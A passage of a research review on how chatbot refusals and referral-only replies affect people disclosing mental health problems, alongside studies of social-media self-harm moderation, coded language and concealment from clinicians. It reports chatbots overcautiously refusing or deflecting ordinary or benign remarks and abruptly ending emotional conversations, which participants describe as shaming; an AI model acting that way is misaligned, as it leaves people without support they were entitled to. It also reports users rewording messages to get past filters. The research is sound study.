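Sending a few prompts hundreds of times would repeat the main weakness of the presentation test. The experiment needs many different accounts. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model gives a referral-only reply, the number is roughly:

n = (z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here d is the share of accounts whose outcome changes between two framings, in either direction, and δ is the smallest net difference researchers want to detect. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks they accept of a false alarm and of missing a real effect, respectively.

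Yildirim's result for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that d is about 0.16. The reported significance level implies that mentioning a mental health condition changed whether the model refused on about 28 of the 176 harmless tasks. Suppose researchers compare the user's own account with each of the other three versions, and want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Then z₁ is 2.39, z₂ is 0.84, and they need about 670 accounts. They would need only about 165 to detect a ten-point difference.

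With 670 accounts, four versions of each and five runs per version, each model would produce 13,400 replies. Software could score most of them for refusal and referral once its scores had been checked against human judgments. Human raters could score support on a random subset of about 120 accounts, or 480 replies per model, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

A smaller test should use longer conversations, like those Aquilina and colleagues simulated, in which either a user slowly reveals their own history or a writer slowly reveals a character's. Researchers should also run part of the experiment on finished products, where a banner or alert might appear in one version and not in another.

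Different results would point to different causes. If the user's own account and the first-person story both received worse replies than the other two versions, models would be reacting to the word "I". If both true accounts received worse replies than both stories, models would be treating the stories better because they were labelled as fiction. If only the user's own account received worse replies, that would be the first direct support for the complaint that models penalise disclosure.

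## Surveys and interviews with users and clinicians

In interviews and surveys, people report how they feel when a chatbot turns them away and what they do next, which tests on models can't show. They describe anger, shame and the loss of a listener, but some also say that a referral helped them. Very few say that they hid a real problem from a chatbot or disguised it. More often, they describe keeping problems from other people and taking them to a chatbot instead.

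### Why people tell a chatbot

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. They defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms someone's usual ways of coping. About 40% of the crises began with a distressing event involving another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. Four respondents (8%) were actively suicidal.

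Among respondents, 33% chose AI because they feared that people would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One respondent's problem was with their boyfriend, who was also their only support. Another had not come out to family or friends and lived in a homophobic area.

In their chats, 44% of the respondents vented, 19% asked for advice and 11% looked for information. A reply that only refers people elsewhere suits venting particularly badly, because someone who is venting mainly wants someone to listen.

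*A Conditional Companion* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people in Britain who had diagnoses such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. One man had withheld information from his therapist that he felt able to tell ChatGPT, because he knew it wouldn't judge him. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. However, nine of the 20 thought a chatbot was not enough in an acute crisis.

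A chatbot's refusal may reach someone who has already decided against talking to anyone else. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries about using chatbots for their mental health. Most used Pi, Inflection's chatbot. A majority said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and redirections to professionals, had disrupted conversations in which they otherwise felt safe. An 18-year-old called Li in the paper said that a rejection after showing strong emotion felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people".

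### The five phases of a refusal

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal while seeking support. From the interviews, the researchers divided the experience into five phases, the first of which begins before the chatbot refuses anything:

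| Phase | What goes wrong | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Users expect a friend or a therapist | Explain the chatbot's limits at the start |
| Trigger | The system misreads what the user wants | Ask a clarifying question before refusing |
| Wording | The message sounds like blame or rejection | Present the limit as the system's own and keep listening |
| Referral | The advice is generic or out of reach | Offer a choice of realistic, local options |
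| Aftermath | Nobody repairs the relationship | Check in later and help the user reach other people |

Some of the anger came from what users expected. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbots as characters, and his acquaintances had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend. When it declined to discuss something, he was furious, because he expected a friend to talk about everything. Therapists normally prevent this kind of surprise by telling new patients when confidentiality has to end, and several professionals wanted chatbots to give a similar warning.

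In the second phase, the system treats an ordinary remark as a risk. While talking about growing old, a man in his late sixties or older mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot answered that it could not give medical advice. Afterwards he no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and he worried about what would happen to what he had told it.

The woman who asked about a prayer had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which she used for spiritual guidance and mental health support. When she was considering ritual uses of the prayer, it told her that it could not break curses for her, though she had not asked it to, and then offered to talk about fiction instead. She attributed the offer to Western assumptions about religion. Hers is the account in the study that comes closest to a chatbot accepting a subject as fiction but not as part of someone's life. But she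 was asking about a religious practice, not disclosing harm, so her experience is not evidence of how chatbots treat such disclosures.

The wording of a refusal can make people feel that they have done something wrong. A disabled woman felt shame when a chatbot told her that the topic she had raised was inappropriate. She preferred a message from Replika, a companion chatbot, saying that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. The professionals expected refusals to hurt people who were already depressed the most. One predicted that such a person would think "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

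A referral can cause further harm if it ignores the person's circumstances. The same woman found suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature distressing because they assumed she could. A therapist in the study said that giving only a crisis number could make it seem as if the AI was "hanging up". She suggested asking the person which of two crisis services they would rather use, which gives them a choice and reminds them that they can make one.

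Users react differently afterwards. The woman with the prayer switched to Google's Gemini, which gave her some guidance but in less depth than she wanted. A man whom a chatbot had refused to help in an online argument came to accept that the refusal was only a safety precaution, but he still felt that nobody could help him. Human helpers can break trust too, and one peer support specialist described clients who vow to say nothing more after a report of suicidal intent leads to a call to the police. But a human helper can work to rebuild that trust, and the specialist doubted that an AI could.

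### When a referral helps

In the survey, Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate written examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The gap is weak evidence that clinicians value caution more than users do. Ratings varied so much within each group that, if each person counts once, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time. The groups also rated different mixes of examples, because users saw ones that matched their own use of chatbots while professionals saw a random selection.

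Across both groups, people rated the long-term effects of refusals (4.07) as better than the short-term effects (3.49). These ratings are predictions about people in short written scenarios, not measurements of anyone's health. They match the story of the man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend and came round to its advice to seek help. At the time he felt he was losing a friend, but he now wishes he had listened sooner. He takes a refusal as a sign that he is getting too worked up, and he says this makes him feel better. He puts his change of mind down partly to living near a crisis centre, which many people don't.

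A woman in *A Conditional Companion* also gave a favourable account. When she told ChatGPT that she was very low, it advised her to call her GP, which she found "very helpful". Participants in that study generally wanted stronger safeguards and clearer routes to human help, but opposed banning the use of chatbots for mental health.

Most of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed supported referrals, even though they knew some users would feel abandoned. One reasoned that a distressed person might misread any reply, so sending them to a human was the safest choice. This is a good argument for including a referral, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot should say nothing else.

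None of the respondents to Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline after talking to a chatbot, even when it had repeatedly told them to. One grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep without calling. This does not prove that the advice was useless. Few respondents were actively suicidal, so many may not have thought a helpline was meant for them, and more than half had never tried one.

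Many respondents took another useful step after the conversation: 22% tried a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One person described the chatbot as a bridge until morning, when they could call their regular therapist. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have done the same without the chatbot. To protect people's privacy, Ajmani and colleagues didn't ask for transcripts, so they couldn't check which kinds of reply came before which actions.

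The researchers recommend that chatbots prepare people to seek help as well as telling them where to find it. A chatbot might help someone choose one person to contact and practise what to say. The researchers accept that this may not suit someone who needs immediate help. For everyone else, the conversation would continue after the referral.

### A proposed name for the harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological damage a chatbot may do when it suddenly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They call the harm secondary because the safeguard, rather than the person's original problem, causes it.

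Ni and Yang argue that people can form a bond with a chatbot as they confide in it, and may feel abandoned if it withdraws when they most need it, especially if other people have rejected them before. The resulting shame or mistrust could discourage them from seeking help again, whether from AI or from people. Ni and Yang compare this with therapy, where professional ethics forbid dropping a client without a proper transition, but they acknowledge that a chatbot is not a therapist and has no such duties.

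Abrupt refusal secondary harm is a concept that hasn't been measured. Ni and Yang illustrate it with one anonymised post from the Chinese social network RedNote, whose author had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Several of their other descriptions of users' reactions match the interviews by Siddals and colleagues, so those descriptions don't add independent evidence. Ni and Yang present no data on how often the harm occurs, how long it lasts or whether it makes people less likely to seek help.

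They also propose an equally untested remedy, the "Compassionate Completion Standard". The chatbot would tell users about its safety rules before any crisis. If a conversation became risky, the chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the relevant rule in plain language and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would make clear that the limit came from its design and not from anything the user had done, and then help plan the next step.

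This differs sharply from the protocol Goel and colleagues tested, which keeps a crisis reply under about 150 words. Someone in immediate danger may need a phone number before a conversation about rules and options. The longer approach seems better suited to people who are distressed but safe for now, and a trial could begin with them. The trial would need to compare an abrupt refusal with a gradual one and follow participants long enough to see whether they confided in anyone again.

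### Complaints from fiction writers

Fiction writers complain a great deal about AI moderation, which suggests that calling something a story doesn't reliably get it better treatment. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in six AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments.

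The researchers looked only at creative tasks, such as writing stories and making pictures. Users of all six products complained that moderation ignored the creative context. They often said the systems blocked violence in horror and fantasy, and blocked romance as sexual content. Some complained that even when the systems didn't refuse outright, the writing was bland or relentlessly positive.

Users also said these products had blocked autobiographies. An autobiography is a true account that the user presents as creative work, so it would be the most useful case for comparing fact with fiction. But Gao and colleagues don't report how many posts concerned autobiographies or whether any of them described abuse or self-harm.

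The posts also can't show how often fiction gets blocked, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", which people rarely use when a request succeeds. Many of the quoted complaints concern image generators, which can block a request over a single ambiguous word. One user reported that ChatGPT's image generator rejected "headshot" in a request for a portrait.

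Some writers changed their wording. One ChatGPT user complained about having to redo a message ten times to find out what had triggered the filter. Another user became so afraid of arbitrary warnings that they stopped using the image generator. In the University of Chicago's account of the study, Gao said that moderation could shift people's "personal expressions from their original purpose".

Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 products and found that only five clearly offered a way to appeal short of legal action. Most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked messages, so rewording may be the only practical option for someone with a single blocked message. A person describing real abuse might also try rewording, but these users were trying to finish stories and pictures.

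### How common are bad experiences?

None of these studies can show what share of disclosures end badly. Tang and colleagues took the examples they asked people to rate from a search of Reddit and news reports for words such as "refuse", "reject" and "guardrails". Only 18 of the 2,791 results described a real refusal in a conversation about mental health, and the researchers condensed those into seven scenarios. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that let them down than about one that politely gave them a useful phone number, so most of the scenarios were negative.

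The participants were also volunteers, and people with a strong opinion or a memorable refusal were probably more willing to take part. The 13 users who had met a refusal are therefore not evidence that 41% of all users have met one.

Other samples probably overrepresent satisfied users. Siddals and colleagues recruited partly through a forum for users of Pi and required at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more, which excluded anyone who gave up after an early refusal. Most participants reported benefits, and some called the experience life-changing. Their complaints about safety measures are more persuasive because they came from people who otherwise liked the product.

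Of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues, 79% also said they were somewhat or extremely satisfied with their most memorable use of AI in a crisis. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of students and a more general sample, likewise reports that negative experiences were uncommon. These results make it hard to argue that most people who confide in a chatbot come away feeling rejected, though they don't prove that the replies were safe, because people can like bad advice.

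Each sample also left out people whose experiences might be very different. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed only adults, and *A Conditional Companion* excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. None of the studies could include anyone who did not survive a crisis.

The chatbots have also changed since these studies. Siddals and colleagues finished their interviews in March 2024, and the two American surveys (Ajmani and colleagues; Tang and colleagues) took place between May and August 2025. The accounts are still good evidence of how a refusal can feel, but not of how often current chatbots refuse.

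### Do people disguise what they need?

The clearest report of self-censorship comes from A.D., a 25-year-old American in the study by Siddals and colleagues. A chatbot had flagged one of his messages, and he couldn't understand why. He said he now avoids such subjects, whether he likes it or not, because a conversation that goes wrong "almost hurts more than it helps". His account is valuable because he links the change directly to the flag. But he is only one of 19 participants, and he describes leaving things out, not turning them into fiction.

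Another participant, Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, reacted in the opposite way. When she told a chatbot that she was depressed, it kept advising her to speak to a professional. She replied that she had already called a local crisis line, which had not helped, and that the chatbot was better than a living person because it was listening. She tried to get past the referral by telling it more about her situation.

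One of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey did disguise who a question was about. Worried about her own symptoms, she asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The researchers compare her question to a web search. She may have wanted a general answer, or found it easier to think about herself from a distance. The earlier comparison of questions about "I" and "someone" suggests that her wording could have brought a more direct answer, but she didn't say she chose it for that reason, and she gave no sign that she was trying to avoid a refusal.

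Tang and colleagues quote nobody who reworded, played down or fictionalised a real problem for a chatbot. Some people may not need to. The woman who switched to Gemini could ask another product the same question, which is easier than inventing a character.

People also use fiction for reasons unrelated to moderation. A 19-year-old whom Siddals and colleagues call Brooklyn had ChatGPT speak as several fictional characters to help her through a painful break-up. One gave her a cynical view of it and another an optimistic one. Isabel, who was 40 and had cut off contact with her family, asked ChatGPT to play her father so that she could hear him forgive her, which she knew would never happen in real life. She had also asked ChatGPT openly about her family, so the role-play did not replace disclosure. Researchers would misunderstand both women if they treated every painful story as a disguised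 cry for help.

None of these research teams set out to count people who disguise their problems, so finding only one clear case of self-censorship doesn't mean the behaviour is rare. People on social media use coded language to avoid moderation that could lose them an audience, whereas someone in a private chat can start again. A survey could ask chatbot users whether they have ever presented their own problem as a friend's or a character's, and let them explain why in their own words. It should also ask whether they first did this before or after a bad reply, because someone who was already hiding the problem out of shame didn't learn to do so from the chatbot.

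## Studies of social platforms: removed posts and coded language

Posts on social platforms are public, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after a rule changed. When Instagram restricted some eating-disorder tags in 2012, users kept posting under misspelled versions, so moderation can lead people to disguise what they write. But in a survey of more than 5,000 people, only about one in ten said newer restrictions on self-harm content had changed what they posted. Public posts can also hurt other people who read them, which gives platforms a reason for removing them that doesn't apply to private chats.

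### Posts about self-harm, scars and recovery

In 2019 several companies, including Meta, changed their rules on self-harm and suicide. The changes included blurring or removing images, adding content warnings and pointing users to sources of help. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people about these measures between March and June 2022, and interviewed 17. The survey respondents were 19 years old on average, and 95% had a history of self-harm.

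The researchers asked about three reasons why a platform might have censored or removed a respondent's post, and how the experience had affected them at the time:

| Reason for removal | Share who had experienced it | Harmful or extremely harmful | Neither | Helpful or extremely helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% | 32% | 8% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% | 10% | 1% |
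| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% | 11% | 3% |

About 90% of people whose posts showing healed scars were removed found the removal harmful, although the paper's summary gives that figure for removed content in general. When the post contained self-harm content, opinions were more divided, and about one person in twelve said the removal had helped.

Scars are different because someone whose old scars are visible in a holiday photo may not be trying to say anything about self-harm. In focus groups before the survey, people described platforms putting warnings on prom pictures because scars were visible. People with scars can't give them to a fictional character, as a writer can with a painful experience, so they can only cover them or stay out of the picture.

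Respondents may sometimes have been wrong about why a platform removed their post, because platforms do not always explain their decisions. Only 34% of respondents who had an account suspended over self-harm content received a clear reason. The answers also cover only how people remembered feeling, so they cannot establish whether anyone's health got worse.

Most respondents (85%) wanted the option to keep a removed post for themselves while the platform hid it from everyone else. Some people in the focus groups had used their accounts as journals and were sad to lose what they had written. Hiding a post would protect other users just as well as deleting it, so the request seems reasonable.

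### The harm to readers

Other results from the same survey strongly support moderation. Among respondents with a history of self-harm, 77% said they had harmed themselves more severely as a result of seeing self-harm content online. Most respondents (83%) had come across such content without searching for it, and 86% had first seen it at age 14 or younger. Only 1.5% said seeing or sharing it improved their mood.

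These percentages don't describe social media users in general. Marchant and colleagues recruited people through a British register of volunteers for self-harm research and through social media campaigns, and excluded anyone who had never seen self-harm content online. Fewer than 5% of respondents were men or boys. The survey also included too few people without a history of self-harm to compare them with those who had one. The researchers acknowledge that people already at greater risk may be more likely to engage with such content, so the survey can't establish how much of the harm the content caused. Still, several thousand people said it had made their self-harm worse, and a platform would be irresponsible to ignore them.

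Half of the respondents thought the restrictions made social media safer, and 35% said the restrictions had changed what they saw. But 79% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated, so many must have believed that the restrictions could protect some people and hurt others.

Warnings may not put many people off. More than 90% of respondents said they would be likely to click on a blurred post with a generic warning. If the warning mentioned self-harm, 36% would be more likely to click and 35% less likely. Referrals did better, with about a third of respondents having contacted one of the professional services that platforms suggest. In Ajmani and colleagues' much smaller study of chatbot users, nobody reported contacting a helpline after their conversation, but the two groups are too different for a fair comparison. The survey also suggests that offering help by text could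 improve referrals, since 80% said they would be more likely to seek or accept help if they could text instead of calling.

Only 9.9% said the 2019 changes had affected what they posted. This is evidence against the idea that most people respond to moderation by hiding what they feel, but the figure may understate the effect. About 61% of respondents were 16 or 17 when they took the survey, so they were about 13 or 14 in 2019, and many had probably posted very little before the rules changed. The reported results also don't separate people who stopped posting about self-harm from people who toned down or disguised their posts.

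The interviews can't fill this gap, because none of the 17 interviewees had had a post removed. One of them worried that removing every mention of self-harm would leave young people isolated and "less willing to speak to someone". This is plausible, but the study didn't follow anyone over time to test it.

### Whose posts disappear

Some groups lose more posts than others. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 American adults and found that 29% had lost content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The figure was 46% for transgender participants and 26% for cisgender ones. Political conservatives also lost posts more often than moderates. Black participants were more likely than white ones to lose a whole account (16% against 10%), but the difference in lost posts was not statistically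 significant.

In a second survey, 207 people from these three groups described their removed posts. Conservatives' removed posts more often broke the rules, for example by making false claims about Covid-19. Transgender and Black participants more often lost posts about their identity or about racism, which either followed the rules or fell into a grey area. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that moderation algorithms disproportionately flag accounts of racism.

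Facebook removed a post in which one transgender participant wrote "Men are trash" in reference to their own sexual assault. A friend who knew about the assault would have understood the post as a survivor's anger, but a moderator who saw only those three words could reasonably have taken them as an insult to men. Because the post didn't describe the assault, its removal doesn't show that Facebook would have taken down a plain account of what happened.

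Haimson and colleagues couldn't see the removed posts, so all of this evidence depends on what participants chose to report. The researchers asked only about removals that participants disagreed with. They describe themselves as politically liberal, and they had to judge from short descriptions whether a post had broken the rules.

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Hindi's *Study* (2024), a University of Michigan news article, describes a 2022 case in which the Board asked for public comments after Instagram removed two transgender users' posts that showed them without shirts. Like pictures of healed scars, these posts showed real people who could not easily have made the same point through a fictional character.

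At least one platform has a written rule that treats a confession worse than fiction. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, quote a Meta rule against content that "admits to personal use" of drugs without acknowledging help to stop. Taken literally, this rule prohibits a man from writing that he takes drugs at weekends, but not from writing that his character does. Other Meta rules might still restrict the story, and this rule concerns drugs, not abuse or self-harm. The rule also gives people a reason to say they are getting help even if they aren't.

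### Misspelled tags on Instagram

Some online communities treat eating disorders as an acceptable way of life, and their members use hashtags to find one another. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of these communities' most common tags, though people could still add those tags to their posts. For other tags, it added a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help.

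Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study by Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and their colleagues of how users responded to the restrictions. The researchers analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that began before the restrictions and ended well after them. Users largely replaced the banned tags with slight misspellings. The 17 restricted terms had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107.

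Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts also came up more often in them than in posts from the wider eating-disorder community. De Choudhury pointed out that someone who searched for a tag after the ban would see dozens of similar, uncensored tags, and so would have more to look at than before.

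The timing is good evidence that the restrictions caused much of the misspelling, because it's hard to think of another reason so many people would stop using the same words. It is weaker evidence that the restrictions made the content worse. The people who learned the new tags were probably the most committed members, and they may have already been writing about suicide before the restrictions. Instagram was also growing quickly in those years, which could have increased likes and comments.

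In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), Gerrard reports that some users later began to avoid hashtags and other written clues that connected their posts with eating disorders. This makes the posts harder to find, both for keyword filters and for anyone who wants to offer support.

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help on the results page, or having the search box suggest recovery-related terms. Either change would keep people where help could reach them. But moderating less overall might do more harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. People sought support in similar ways on all three, but weaker moderation on Twitter/X allowed echo chambers to form that amplified pro-anorexia content. The platforms also differ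 in other ways, so moderation may not explain the whole difference. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence against blocking individual words than against moderation in general.

### Coded words on TikTok

Misspelled tags are an early example of coded language (also called algospeak), the altered or substitute words people use to avoid moderation. Instagram had good reason to restrict much of what the eating-disorder communities shared, but people on TikTok also use coded language for subjects the rules allow.

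In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed users about why they use coded language. The users wanted to avoid unfair penalties and "shadowbanning", in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author. The researchers concluded that coded language helps people avoid penalties but often gets in the way of making good content. A video about surviving abuse might therefore stay online but be harder to follow, especially for viewers who don't know the code.

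The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts about subjects including suicide, race, gender and sexuality, according to *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, an Illinois News Bureau interview with Calhoun.

Users often can't tell whether a word is risky. The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) explains that someone whose video gets few views doesn't know whether an algorithm limited its reach or the video just wasn't good. This uncertainty has encouraged some people to discuss serious subjects in silly-sounding language and others to avoid certain subjects altogether. Coded language is therefore evidence of what people believe about moderation, and they may be avoiding words that no platform penalises. The same could happen with chatbots if people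 heard that honest messages are refused, even if they usually aren't.

Sometimes a single word does seem to matter. Gomes and Sultan report that Release, a British charity that gives advice on drugs and the law, added the word "drugs" to the title of its Instagram account. Instagram then told Release it would not recommend the account to other users until the charity edited three older posts. The change of title appears to have triggered an automatic review, even though Release was trying to keep people safe.

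### Searching in plain words and in code

Coded language can also change what people find. For *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, Haime and Biddle (2025) opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, Tumblr and Tellmi, a British app where young people discuss their mental health. They searched for ordinary words such as "suicide" and "self-harm", and then for coded terms, which they did not publish.

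On Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr, searches for "suicide" and "self-harm" returned only sources of help, not posts. All three returned posts for at least one coded term, and these searches led to more graphic and harmful content and to other coded tags. A teenager who typed the plain word would therefore see a helpline but no stories from people who had recovered, while one who knew a coded term would find posts by other people, some of whom might be encouraging self-harm.

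A search page that shows a helpline and no posts is similar to a chatbot reply that only gives a referral. But showing everything isn't a good solution either. When the researchers searched Instagram for "anorexia" or "bulimia", they could continue past the help page to results that mixed posts about recovery with posts that promoted disordered eating.

Tellmi handled both kinds of search better. Searches for suicide and self-harm returned moderated discussions about support and recovery, and a search for a coded term returned nothing harmful. Human moderators check every post before it appears. If they reject a post, they briefly explain why to its author, who can reply. However, nobody can post between 11 p.m. and 8.30 a.m., when the moderators are offline, although people may well need support at night. Haime and Biddle think that checking every post is probably not feasible for the large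 platforms.

The moderators had evidently accepted the coded term as normal language. Haime and Biddle suggest that when platforms censor common words, the substitutes can become ordinary vocabulary. Someone who uses a coded word may have learned it from friends and may not be trying to hide anything.

The researchers searched for posts but didn't write any, so the study can't show whether a platform would have removed a person's disclosure in plain words but kept the same disclosure in coded language. The study also records what two researchers saw on new accounts, and the platforms may have changed since then.

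### How far the parallel with fiction goes

Of the behaviours researchers have observed on a large scale, coded language is the closest to disguising a real problem as fiction. A person who misspells "suicide" and a person who writes about "my character Anna" may both be trying to keep their meaning while avoiding a system's reaction. The Instagram study also records many people's behaviour before and after a restriction, which the interviews with chatbot users do not.

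Both kinds of disguise can keep people from getting help. On the three large platforms, the plain word brings up sources of support. With a chatbot, the laws in California and New York most clearly call for a referral when people speak openly about themselves. Someone who attributes their suicidal thoughts to Anna may avoid an unwanted interruption but also miss an offer of help they would have accepted.

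Evidence that people misspell words doesn't establish that they also turn their own crises into stories, because fiction conceals much more than a changed spelling. A person who posts that they've been thinking about suicide, with "suicide" misspelled, is still talking about themselves. Friends who understand the code can ask if they are all right, and several of Marchant and colleagues' interviewees said they often contact people they are worried about. A person who writes a story about Anna has hidden the fact that they are the one in trouble.

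Misspelling a word can defeat a filter that looks for exact words, but it is also less likely to work on a chatbot, because a language model can usually work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Changing who the message is about might make more difference. That could give chatbot users a stronger reason to choose fiction, although no study here has tested whether they do.

Coded terms also spread more easily in public posts than in private chats. When one Instagram user invented a new tag, everyone who saw it could copy it, which helps explain how 17 terms could turn into hundreds. Someone in a private chat can't see how other people have phrased the same problem unless they look for advice elsewhere.

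For judging moderation, the most important difference between a social platform and a private chat is who else reads the message. A platform may be right to hide a true and sincere account of self-harm, even if this hurts its author, because a 13-year-old might come across it. A private chat has no such reader. A chatbot company may still need to limit what the chatbot says back, but protecting other users can't justify refusing to hear the account.

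Friends may see and respond to a post before a platform removes it, whereas nobody else has seen a message that a chatbot refuses to engage with. Among Marchant and colleagues' respondents, about half of the posts removed for self-harm content had been online for more than a day.

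## Research on crisis support and the decision to tell

Researchers have asked many people why they hide abuse and suicidal thoughts from others. Therapy clients often fear that they will be sent to hospital if they are honest, and abuse survivors often fear that a listener will report what they say. Some people stop talking after a bad reaction, although an experiment with students found no clear effect from a single bad reply. Fiction offers a way to avoid these risks, but it can also help people for reasons unrelated to hiding.

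### Hiding suicidal thoughts from a therapist

Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, cites a survey of 547 therapy clients in which 31% admitted having lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. To find out why, Blanchard analysed written answers from 107 clients who had concealed such thoughts. Of these clients, 73% feared a practical consequence, and 52% mentioned being forced into hospital. Only 28% gave an emotional reason such as shame.

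Some of these clients believed that any mention of suicide would get them locked up. One had never come close to an attempt but lied because she feared the therapist would commit her. Others had been in psychiatric hospitals before. One client was hospitalized as a child after threatening suicide, and a nurse there said the child should be ashamed of a sexual trauma. The client has since thought about suicide but has never told anyone.

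Blanchard also asked what therapists could do to make honesty easier. Of about 65 clients who answered, 32 wanted some assurance about when a therapist would report them or send them to hospital. Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), which appears to use part of the same sample, suggests that clients may overestimate the consequences of disclosure. Some clinicians already try to correct this. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, therapists with military clients say they explain early on that suicidal thoughts alone don't mean a trip to hospital. This is sensible, but interviews with therapists can't show whether their clients then tell them more.

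Some people fear embarrassment or judgment more than being hospitalized. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two American surveys in which 37% to 38% of people with suicidal thoughts, and 42% of people who had suffered abuse, had hidden this from a clinician. More than 70% of those who hid something said they were embarrassed, and more than half did not want to be judged or lectured. The surveys pooled the reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse and sexual assault, so fear of being hospitalized would not have applied to many of the answers.

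Rates of concealment also vary by country. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had had suicidal thoughts. The share who had hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. Of 513 young Australians in therapy, 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts, according to Life in Mind's account of the study *Non-disclosing youth*. The study found that their most common worry was that the clinician would not keep the information confidential.

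People may also find it easier to disclose something on a screen than to another person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than a day later. Some may have felt better by then, but it seems unlikely that most did.

People who hide suicidal thoughts from a clinician may still tell someone else. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found that 76% of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told somebody.

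### Bad reactions and silence

Most of these clients were guessing how a listener would react, whereas rape survivors who tell someone and then stop talking have already seen at least one reaction. In *Being Silenced*, Ahrens (2006) studied eight such women, chosen from 102 survivors interviewed in Chicago. All eight had told someone within three days of the rape, had received at least one bad reaction, and had then told nobody for at least nine months.

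One woman, whom Ahrens calls Linda, told a counsellor who had helped her in the past. He blamed her for staying overnight with someone she barely knew, and she did not speak about the rape again for 13 years. Therese's best friend did not blame her, but was so upset that Therese felt she had to do the comforting. For three of the eight women, bad reactions made it seem useless to tell anyone else. For three others, they reinforced self-blame, and for the other two, they reinforced doubts about whether the experience counted as rape.

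Ahrens chose the worst cases, so they show how a reaction can silence someone but not how often this happens. Most survivors have better experiences when they tell someone. *Will you be there for me?* reports that 67% to 80% of sexual assault victims tell someone, and that most of those who tell family or friends get at least one positive reaction. The paper draws on a research review by the psychologist Sarah Ullman, whose questionnaire about social reactions Ahrens used.

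But a positive reaction may not make up for a negative one. Campbell, Ahrens and colleagues (2001), in *Social Reactions to Rape Victims*, interviewed 102 survivors and concluded that negative reactions from family and friends hindered recovery, while positive ones made a negligible difference overall. Survivors also can't easily predict how people will react. Sudderth, in *It'll Come Right Back at Me*, interviewed 30 survivors and found that this unpredictability made all of them more hesitant to talk.

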